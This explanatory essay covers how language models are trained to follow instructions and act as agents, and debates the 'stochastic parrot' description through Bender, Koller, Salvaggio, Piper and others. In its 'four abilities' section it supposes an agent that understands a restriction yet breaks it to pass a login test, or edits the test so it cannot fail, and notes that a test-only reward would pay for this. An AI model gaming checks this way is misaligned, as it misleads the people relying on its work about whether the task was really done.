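# Do language models understand instructions? What the "stochastic parrot" description captures and what it misses

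## How a text predictor comes to follow instructions and act

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do agents, which respond to a typed request by searching files, running programs and editing code until they have a result. People disagree about whether these systems understand the requests they receive. Some call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for machines that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Others think these systems at least partly understand what the user wants.

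Programmers give agents instructions such as "Make the failing login test pass without changing the public interface." A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the outcome. The public interface is the set of functions, with their names and inputs, that other programs call. This instruction states a goal and a restriction but leaves out nearly everything else, including which file contains the fault and how to run the test. It also doesn't mention that the programmer presumably wants people to be able to log in, which a passing test suggests but doesn't guarantee.

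### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. Willison (2026), in *Changes to How coding agents work*, shows the words "the cat sat on the", with a space at the end, as a list of six integers. For a text of L tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it:

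$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If each word counts as one token, the probability of "make the test pass" is p(make) × p(the | make) × p(test | make the) × p(pass | make the test). This equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence and is the starting point of the mathematical account in *Large Language Models* (2026). Models differ in how they estimate the factors. The n-gram models of earlier decades used only the n−1 preceding tokens. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that they stalled because most long sequences are too rare to count and the number of parameters grows very rapidly with n. A neural network can condition on thousands of tokens at once.

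Pretraining sets the network's parameters using a very large body of text. At every position in the text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to give the token that came next a higher probability. To produce text, the software runs the network on the tokens so far, picks one token from the resulting probability distribution (either the most likely one or one chosen at random in proportion to its probability), appends it and repeats. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a string of a few letters.

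The procedure treats a request like any other text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user wants. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the model's faults partly to this training. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three similar requests, about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

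This happens because the model estimates p(y | x), the probability that a continuation y follows a prompt x in text like its training text. On the web, a line such as this one often appears among similar lines, in a worksheet or a list of essay topics, so more such lines are a probable continuation. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

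A model fresh from pretraining tends to continue an instruction as text rather than follow it, but not always. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about a piece of code to which GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, and reports that about half the time GPT-3 did answer it. Given the login instruction, a pretrained model might repair the code, or it might write the next three tickets of an imaginary bug tracker.

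A user can make a pretrained model more likely to do a task by changing the prompt, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the task. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents try to carry out the later stages of training themselves, pretrained models scored 7.5% overall when given only the task and 18.1% when given examples first. The instruction-trained baseline scored 51.1%.

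### What post-training adds

Post-training covers everything after that first stage. The classic case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI made the default for its customers in January 2022. As a first step, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The network still learned to predict the next token, but now in documents where an answer follows a request. After enough of these examples, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of an instruction.

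Verma (2026) describes a limit of imitation in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training small agents. Verma trained a model on thousands of expert search sessions in which the searcher looked at thin results and tried a better query. The model learned to write tidy queries and confident answers, but not to judge when to keep searching. On a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

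Human ratings supply a different signal, since people can often say which of two answers is better without being able to write the best one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers to rank at a time. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each prompt and answer a score r(x, y). For every pair in which labellers preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, its training minimised

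$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores is then the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer: a gap of 0 means even chances, a gap of 2 about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It maximises the average of

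$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this step, and β controls the penalty for drifting away from π_ref. Without that penalty, the model can drift into producing text that the reward model scores highly but that reads badly to people.

On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training used under 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, so OpenAI concluded that it mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. The ratings are only an indirect measure of what users want, though, because the labellers had to infer what the customers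 meant, and any two labellers agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

Some tasks need no rater, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run a test suite on a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, keeps the objective above but replaces the learned score with the program's result, 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. A common method has the model attempt each task many times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the successes more probable and those of the failures less so. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

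*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full recipe from current practice at Amazon, which takes a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages. The first stage trains the model on nine million example answers, all from public datasets and some generated by other language models. Six rounds of reinforcement learning follow, on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work. Training against a learned reward model comes last because a learned score is the easiest to game, and putting this stage late leaves less time for that to happen.

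The instruction-following round of training is the most relevant to the login example. Ouyang and colleagues had reported that InstructGPT struggled with prompts containing several explicit constraints. Chang and colleagues had another model write 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each, such as a set number of paragraphs or words, or a given word used exactly once, along with a small program to check each constraint. Another 13,000 staged conversations added instructions and revised earlier ones. The model was rewarded only when its answer met every condition. Scores rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, which tests hard formatting constraints, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-challenge, where the instructions are spread over a whole conversation.

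Other teams arrange the training stages differently. The final stage in *Olmo 3* (2025) combines rewards from programs that check the output with rewards from a judging model, over roughly 100,000 prompts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) rejects a fixed sequence and instead trains separate experts for separate domains, then merges their parameters.

The scores alone don't show how much of the gain is new ability and how much is more reliable use of old ability. In Verma's small-scale runs, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The coding round of Chang and colleagues raised first-attempt success by 7.3 points and success within eight attempts by 2.3, so reliability again accounts for most of the improvement.

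### From writing to acting

Even a model that answers well only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Willison sums up a coding agent as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop". The system prompt is text that the harness puts before the user's text to describe the tools and the format for calling them. In Willison's example, to get a weather report, the model ends its turn with a specially marked line that names a function and a city. The harness finds the line, runs the function, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

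For the login instruction the loop might run as follows.

1. The harness joins the system prompt and the instruction and passes both to the model.
2. The model writes a passage of reasoning that serves as a plan: run the test, find the cause, repair the function, run all the tests.
3. It writes a tool call, in this case the command that runs the login test. The harness executes the command.
4. The harness appends the output. The test tried to sign in as "Ana@example.com", and the function found no such user, because the database keeps addresses in lower case.
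5. The model continues from this longer text, which now includes the error message. It requests the file that defines `log_in(email, password)`, then writes an edit that converts the address to lower case, then calls the test again.
6. Once the tests pass, the model writes a short report in place of another tool call, and the loop ends.

The plan, the commands and the report are all continuations, each sampled from p(y | x). With each round, x grows to include what the tools returned.

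Developers now train models on this loop directly. One of the agent rounds in *Rufus-Air* uses small artificial services, such as a music library with a tool for creating playlists, and a program checks at the end whether the database contains the right playlist. The round is meant to teach the model a general habit of planning, issuing well-formed calls, reading the results and recovering from errors. The coding round gives the model a single tool, which runs any shell command, and tasks that take tens to hundreds of calls. At the end, the environment runs the task's tests and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. This round was short and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, only from 65.6 to 67.8. The finished model scored 65.6 again.

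### Four abilities, four ways to fail

The login repair draws on several abilities at once, and an agent can have one without another.

Fluency means producing text that reads as well formed and natural. For an agent, this includes code that parses and tool calls that the harness can read. An agent without fluency might write an edit with an unclosed bracket. Before it saw any examples, Verma's search agent wrote malformed queries, and every attempt scored the same, so reinforcement learning had no score differences to learn from. Large current models seldom make such errors. When the coding round of *Rufus-Air* began, 98 to 100% of answers already had the required format.

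Comprehension means working out what an input says and what its writer wants, as shown by what the system then does. An agent can fail at this even when its code is flawless and its steps are sensible given its misreading. For example, an agent told to leave the interface unchanged could easily take "interface" to mean the login page people see on their screens. It would then leave the page alone but rename the inputs of `log_in`, which would break every program that calls the function.

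Planning is choosing and ordering the steps towards the goal. An agent that understands the request correctly can still plan badly. For example, it might start to rewrite the password code before looking at the error message, break three other tests, and spend the rest of its budget undoing the damage. On Verma's account, the agent that answered after one thin search also failed at planning, because it couldn't judge when to take another step.

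That leaves compliance, which is acting on the instruction as understood. The agent might record in its plan that `log_in` must keep its two inputs, then add a third because this is the quickest way to pass a test, or edit the test so that it cannot fail. In either case, the agent worked out the restriction correctly but did not act on it.

The finished code may not show which of these happened. A third input to `log_in` looks the same whether the agent misread "interface" or set aside a restriction that it had written down correctly, so a reader needs the record of the agent's steps to tell which. Ouyang and colleagues drew a rough version of this distinction in 2022, when their labellers marked separately whether an answer attempted the wrong task and whether it satisfied the constraints in the instruction. A reward that depends only on passing tests doesn't distinguish between the two.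 If the login task came up in such training, an agent that changed the public interface would earn the full reward unless a test called the function in the old way. Verma makes the more general point that automatic checkers can still check the wrong thing, even though no one can flatter them.

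## What the phrase "stochastic parrot" claims

Anyone who asks whether an agent misread "interface" or ignored a restriction it had understood is assuming that the agent can understand the word at all. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, has argued since before ChatGPT existed that a system trained only to predict text cannot understand words.

The philosopher John Searle gave a famous version of this doubt in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room full of rule books. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the books and copies out the ones the rules prescribe, producing answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. Searle concluded that following rules about shapes, which is all a computer program does, isn't enough for understanding. According to the "systems reply", the understanding belongs to the man,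 the books and the room together. Searle answered that if the man memorised the books and left the room, he would contain the whole system and still not know a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply think the man would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't.

### Why form alone should not teach meaning

Searle assumed that the room gives perfect answers. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) asked whether a system could learn to give such answers if it had only ever seen the shapes of the symbols. The paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter argument, which *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the "Semantics Megathread".

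Bender and Koller start from definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things that speakers want to convey or bring about. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Bender and Koller distinguish this intent from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant wherever people use the expression. A listener works out the intent from the conventional meaning, the situation, and guesses about the speaker. If someone says that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that this means putting a hand inside the coat. In the login instruction, "interface" has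 several conventional meanings, and the programmer intends one of them.

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

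O manages small talk because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A describes a coconut catapult that she has invented and asks what B thinks. O has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to praise such messages, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this, but only because she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't connect her words with sticks or bears, so it can't help. Bender and Koller note that A would now detect the deception if she survived. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, returned "You're not going to get away with this!" when they typed in a similar plea.

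Bender and Koller illustrate the principle more plainly with two other cases. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs, must execute a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two, must count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous because the training data lacks what the task needs, and more data of the same kind wouldn't supply it. They also deny that children learn language from form alone, citing an experiment in which infants in English-speaking homes learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television.

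Bender and Koller's argument applies only to language models, which they define as systems trained solely to predict strings. They exempt systems whose training includes anything more, such as photographs paired with text or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also concede that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these tests could conceivably learn what Java means.

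Post-training supplies signals of this kind through human ratings and rewards for code that passes its tests. So the octopus argument, on its own terms, doesn't rule out that such an agent could learn the meaning of code, though this doesn't establish that it does.

Bender and Koller also used the story to predict that any system trained on form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people keep producing new intents and no one can memorise a reply to each. In an appendix, they argued that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced some weeks before the paper's conference, could already do such sums. Today's chatbots, which have had post-training, also give adequate advice about bears.

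Good answers alone don't refute the claim about meaning, and Bender and Koller anticipated this in the case of translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems ever matched those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. A critic can say the same about any task that a model masters, though each time the word "understanding" becomes less informative about what a system can do.

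### Replies to the octopus

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts in the system that uses it. This fits words such as "justice" or "unicorn", which people understand without having anything to point at. If a model's internal states stand in roughly the right relations to one another, the model has captured part of the meaning without contact with the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller try to settle whether models capture meaning from the training data and training objective, but on this view one would have to examine the models' internal states.

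Bender and Koller had considered a similar idea. They grant that neural networks represent which words are similar, but call this a weak reflection of meaning. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for concrete words, because the same relations between words might fit more than one set of things in the world. It is less persuasive for "without", "unless" or "interface", because most of what there is to know about these words seems to be how they relate to other words and to what programs do.

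In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on externalism, the philosophical view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history in a community, not only on what is in the speaker's head. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when they say "elm", because they got the word from people whose use of it traces back to the trees. Bender and Koller fault the octopus for being unable to pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but by that standard many people don't know what "elm" refers to. The text that models learn from has the right kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models' words may refer too.

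If they are right, the octopus argument loses one of its premises, but reference is only a small part of understanding an instruction. An agent's word "interface" could refer to interfaces even when the agent edits the wrong one.

Historians have their own objection to tying meaning to intent. *mapping latent spaces* points out that they routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and political trends, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. That is a good reason to think people can learn something from a model's text, but it isn't evidence about whether the model understood the request. Bender and Koller already accept that A can make sense of the octopus's messages.

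### The passage in the 2021 paper

The phrase appeared the following year in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Timnit Gebru lost her job as head of Google's AI ethics team because of the paper, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026).

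Most of the paper covers other topics, including the energy and money that large models consume, who bears that burden, and whose words the training data contains. GPT-2's data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which would also remove text by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. The paper recommends collecting only as much data as a team can document. It also lists harms, including the arrest of a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

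Bender and colleagues introduce the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a section on why readers take a model's output for meaningful text. They show a passage in which GPT-3 answers a question about a Russian mercenary leader with a detailed biography, and they call it only "seemingly coherent". People who communicate build a picture of each other's beliefs and intentions, even when they have never met. Bender and colleagues argue that readers automatically do the same with a model's text, although no one with beliefs or intentions produced it.

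The definition follows, and its parts make rather different claims.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent". On this view, when an agent reports "I fixed the login function", nobody meant to tell the programmer anything. A footnote adds that steering a model towards a topic or style doesn't amount to intent, and suggests testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Intent then depends partly on social arrangements, since a company could go some way towards meeting this test by accepting liability for its agent's reports, without changing the model.

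"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This is the most clearly empirical part of the description, since researchers can look inside a network for such a model. Salvaggio (2026) reads it more narrowly, to mean that a model's text draws on how people speak about the world, not on the state of the world. Live train times, for example, are useful to a user but reach the model as more text.

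The same goes for "any model of the reader's state of mind". Salvaggio finds this the hardest part to accept, because companies use human ratings, such as the rankings of InstructGPT's answers, to fit the output to an imagined reader.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives as its reason that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Taken literally, this is wrong, because much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with others. Salvaggio defends it by saying that the data preserves the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them, which returns to the argument of the octopus thought experiment.

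In the most quoted part, the authors describe a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training. "Haphazardly" is hard to reconcile with their own remark that these models seem coherent over whole paragraphs. "Sequences" is ambiguous. If a sequence can be a single word, the description fits every writer. If it has to be a long phrase, the description is a specific claim about copying, which researchers can test by measuring how novel a model's output is.

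In the definition, a model stitches together linguistic forms according to "probabilistic information about how they combine". That describes pretraining accurately, but after post-training the probabilities no longer just reflect how words combine in existing text. The final claim, that the model does this "without any reference to meaning", depends on the argument from form.

### What Bender says in 2026

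In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender calls the phrase a description rather than an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She uses it to describe language models but doesn't apply it to "AI". In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she explains that she distrusts the term "AI" because people use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs and produce text, and the shared name suggests that a single technology can do all of these.

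New sentences don't refute the description either, in her view, because "stochastic" already allows for new combinations. This is fair, since a system that picks each word at random from a probability distribution will soon write something nobody has written before.

She concedes that models trained on images as well as text may meet her definition of understanding in a very thin sense. This follows from the 2020 paper, which said that models lacked a link between words and something outside language. Captioned photographs provide one. The sense is presumably so thin because connecting "dog" with pictures of dogs still falls far short of working out why someone mentioned a dog.

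Bender's other recent statements concern the people who read and describe these systems. She told El País that models manipulate only form, and that readers automatically imagine an author. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she blames companies for deliberately strengthening this illusion, for example by having a chatbot call itself "I" or display the moving dots that usually mean a person is typing. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie object to verbs such as "think" and "understand" for the same reason. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned programmers in 1976 against naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and then try to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. This is sound advice, and it leaves open the possibility that a programmer will succeed.

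### From parrots to flocks

In February, Salvaggio (2026) tried to extend the parrot description to agents, which are more than language models, in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He wrote that agents "stack these parrots" so that models check and extend one another's output, and he called the result a "stochastic flock". He was answering the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, who had argued that calling AI autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023 but no longer is. Salvaggio agreed that agents can write code and rewrite it until it works, but he denied that this undermines the critics, because their objections to bias, waste and missing accountability never depended on the systems being useless. In one of his examples, a single man has a budgeting program written with a fixed value that suits him, and the program later causes a single mother to incur overdraft fees.

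The parrot image leaves out part of how an agent works. In the login repair, the decisive information came from the failed test, which was the result of running code rather than predicting text. Salvaggio's point about train times still applies, because the model received the failure as text. But the state of the program determined that text, and a wrong repair would have changed it. The octopus had no such feedback from the islands.

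Some months later, Salvaggio announced that he was "stepping back" from describing agents as parrots, and he explained why in *On Flocks*. When he defended the phrase to a room of people who design agents, he realised that many stop listening as soon as they hear it. Mitchell, who helped coin the phrase, had published a post titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, which separates AI systems from the language models inside them. Bender had criticised his wish to reclaim the word "AI", so he doubted that he was the right person to defend her work. None of these reasons is a new finding about agents, and he says that he doesn't disagree with the original description of models. His one quibble is with "without any reference to meaning", because some fields define meaning in ways that would include what models do.

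Bender replied publicly that the hostility to this particular metaphor is "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed. She also asked him what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors had denied. He answered that they generate text, images and code, and that the output is sometimes what people asked for.

### Seven claims under one name

People use "stochastic parrot" to mean different things, which causes much of the confusion. Critics of the phrase have distinguished seven claims, which can be challenged on different grounds.

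1. A model is only a table of which tokens tend to follow which. Evidence against this would be sensible output after sequences that never occurred in training, or internal states that track something other than word frequencies.
2. A model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning, however good its answers are. This becomes testable once someone names the operation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic, says that reasoning needs explicit symbols and variables, which researchers can look for. If nobody names an operation, nothing can count against the claim.
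3. A model's competence is a surface pattern left by training and will break down on unfamiliar inputs. This is the easiest to test, and steady success on tasks unlike the training data would refute it.
4. A model can't change its mind, because its parameters stay fixed after training. An agent that reads an error message and revises its plan is evidence against the plain version. Someone who accepts only changes to the parameters would need to see a model that keeps learning in use, which is an engineering problem.
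5. Using language means being answerable to other people, and models aren't. No test of ability bears on this, but laws and contracts could.
6. A model has no goals of its own. Behaviour that persists towards an end across obstacles, without instructions to do so, would count against this, unless the critic dismisses every such goal as borrowed from the training or the user.
7. A model lacks consciousness, a soul or some other ingredient that computation can't provide. No performance could refute this. It also has nothing to do with chance or with parroting, and few serious critics rely on it.

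The list omits the claim that the octopus illustrates, that a model's words have no connection to things outside language. For that claim, Bender and Koller specified that success would mean running the Java program or counting the jumping dogs.

The claim about tables needs more care, because both sides get it partly wrong. A common rebuttal is that language models aren't Markov chains, meaning processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. Formally, a model with a finite context is one. If the context holds L tokens, then once the text is at least that long,

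$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t)$$

The state is the string of the last L tokens. Each step adds a token and drops the oldest. The state doesn't need to include the network's internal states, however rich they are, because the software can compute them from the tokens in the context.

But a Markov chain needn't be a table of counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible states. One n-gram model that Bender and colleagues describe had 1.8 trillion entries, or about 10^12. A pure table would have no counts for almost any long prompt, the problem that stalled n-gram models. A network computes its probabilities from parameters that all the states share, so it can respond to a bug report that nobody has written before. Calling the network a Markov chain doesn't explain what this computation involves, since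 any computer with a finite memory that runs on its own also moves from state to state, with each step depending only on the current one.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) explicitly contrasts n-gram models with the newer networks, and it doesn't claim that the networks are tables of counts. Its phrase "stitching together" observed sequences encourages that confusion, though, because it describes an n-gram model rather well.

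The critics' more serious charge is that people who lose the argument over one of these claims move to another without admitting it. The charge doesn't apply to Bender if she never offered a hypothesis. That defence works for the phrase as a name for systems trained to predict strings, but not for what she and her co-authors have said alongside it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* states that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models take tests of understanding, and that altering the test data can show this. The evidence concerned BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of reasoning about arguments, its score fell to chance once researchers had balanced the data so that certain words no longer gave the answers away. On another, designed to defeat shortcuts based on overlapping words, it fell well below chance. If a falling score shows that understanding is absent,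 a score that holds up must be some evidence that it is present.

Her public statements go further. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. As a statement about accuracy, this is false. Amazon's model from the previous section repaired about two thirds of a set of real software faults, and random edits would have repaired almost none. She may mean that the same process produces right and wrong answers and doesn't aim at truth, which is a different and more defensible claim. The encyclopedia article even uses the word "hypothesis", which she now rejects for the phrase. In it, Bender offers an "alternative hypothesis" to claims that models reason, namely that they model the distribution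 of word forms and the people testing them misinterpret the results.

Still, the charge that critics have retreated goes too far when it treats them all as one party. One critic may use the phrase to mean that models have no goals, and another to mean that nobody answers for their output, without either having retreated. Bender's account of meaning hasn't shifted either, since the concession about image models follows from what she wrote in 2020. But her view now predicts less. In 2020, she and Koller expected a system without meaning to fail at simple sums and to be no help to someone facing a bear, whereas the description she defends in 2026 is compatible with a model that succeeds at both.

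## The case that models understand, and the case that they partly do

Bender denies that models understand words, partly because they learn by predicting them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, draws the opposite conclusion. In a 2023 interview, quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), he said that a network learning to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", which includes people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations".

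### Predicting the end of a detective novel

In Sutskever's best-known example, a model reads a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective says "the murderer is", and has to predict the name. Knowing which words usually follow that phrase hardly helps, because any character's name could come next. A reader who has kept track of the clues can do better. Sutskever infers that a model which predicts such names well has, in some sense, understood the book. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has likewise argued in interviews that nobody could predict the next word very accurately without understanding the words before it.

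A rough calculation shows how hard training pushes a model in this direction. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is

$$-\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where x_{t+1} is the token that actually came next. If a model finds four suspects equally likely, the penalty for the name is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it has solved the case and gives the culprit a probability of 95%, the penalty is about 0.05. Solving the murder therefore saves about 1.34, but only once in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens, which comes to 0.000013 per token. Similar savings turn up wherever a text depends on something said much earlier. Still, spelling, grammar and stock phrases affect nearly every token, so a model gains far more from learning those.

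A model could also name the murderer without understanding the story, since mystery writers seldom choose the first person the police arrest and plenty of web pages give away endings. So the example shows that understanding a story would help with prediction, but not that every good predictor understands. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a more modest version of the argument in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. If telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge improves a model's predictions, training will tend to produce a network that can tell them apart. They add that the same networks memorise passages word for word and exploit shallow correlations. Finding out which of these lies behind a given answer requires examining the trained model.

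Sutskever doesn't claim that the results match human understanding. In autumn 2025 he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His two views are compatible, since a model might learn a great deal about the world and still apply that knowledge badly in unfamiliar situations.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that prediction is only one stage of training. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), she describes trying a copy of GPT-2 that had only been pretrained. It continued her question about the president in 1880 instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it produced muddled text about a Mrs. Taylor and some old letters, while a current chatbot wrote verse, though not very well. Piper concludes that "stochastic parrot"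 described models at the pretraining stage, and that almost all the intelligent behaviour people now see comes from later training.

A reader commented under the article that models are next-token predictors at every stage, because later training only shifts the probabilities. This correctly describes the output, but the meaning of "predict" changes during training. In pretraining, the probabilities estimate how an existing text continues. When Amazon trained its model to repair software, there was no existing text to predict, so the probabilities described a way of acting.

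The reader's other point, that most of the information in a model comes from pretraining, is harder to answer. OpenAI concluded that InstructGPT's training mostly unlocked what GPT-3 could already do, which is hard to reconcile with Piper's "almost all". GPT-2 is also a weak baseline, since the much larger GPT-3 sometimes answered questions without any post-training.

Piper also argues from what agents do. She told Claude that she needed a pretrained model for her article and didn't want "an insane hassle". Within five minutes, it had GPT-2 running on her laptop. When a video game Claude was modifying for her crashed, she wrote that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the latest screenshot, read the message and fixed the fault. Neither request spelled out the steps, so these are fair examples of comprehension in the sense of working out what someone wants. But they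 are anecdotes from a satisfied user. The reader who objected had tried one of Anthropic's models on a large feature and spent so long hunting subtle bugs that using it was break-even at best.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that language models are next-token predictors but argues that this matters much less than people think. He distinguishes the process that shapes a system from what then goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Within a lifetime, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. A child may learn to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but once the child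 has learned, they simply add.

Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. The network can develop any procedure that predicts well. He cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts line breaks, which is literally a next-token task. The network represents the relevant quantities as positions on spirals in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the spirals, rather than looking up which token usually follows the last one.

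Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake that Alexander describes the "redescription fallacy". The fallacy is to infer that because training rewarded prediction, a model only predicts and so can't reason. Exposing it removes a popular argument against understanding but doesn't provide one in favour, since evolution also produced jellyfish, which few people think understand much.

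Melanie Mitchell also rejects the comparison with people, because humans are curious and keep intervening in the world to see what happens, while a language model passively predicts whatever text it receives. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits agents less well. An agent in training chooses its own commands and learns from the results, although someone else has chosen the task.

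### Judging by behaviour

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current models already have general intelligence. They say machines should be held to the standard people use to judge one another's understanding: "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, 2026). Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, San Diego, describes the three tiers of evidence they propose. The lowest includes holding an adequate conversation, the middle includes olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest includes revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors judge that leading models have reached the first two.

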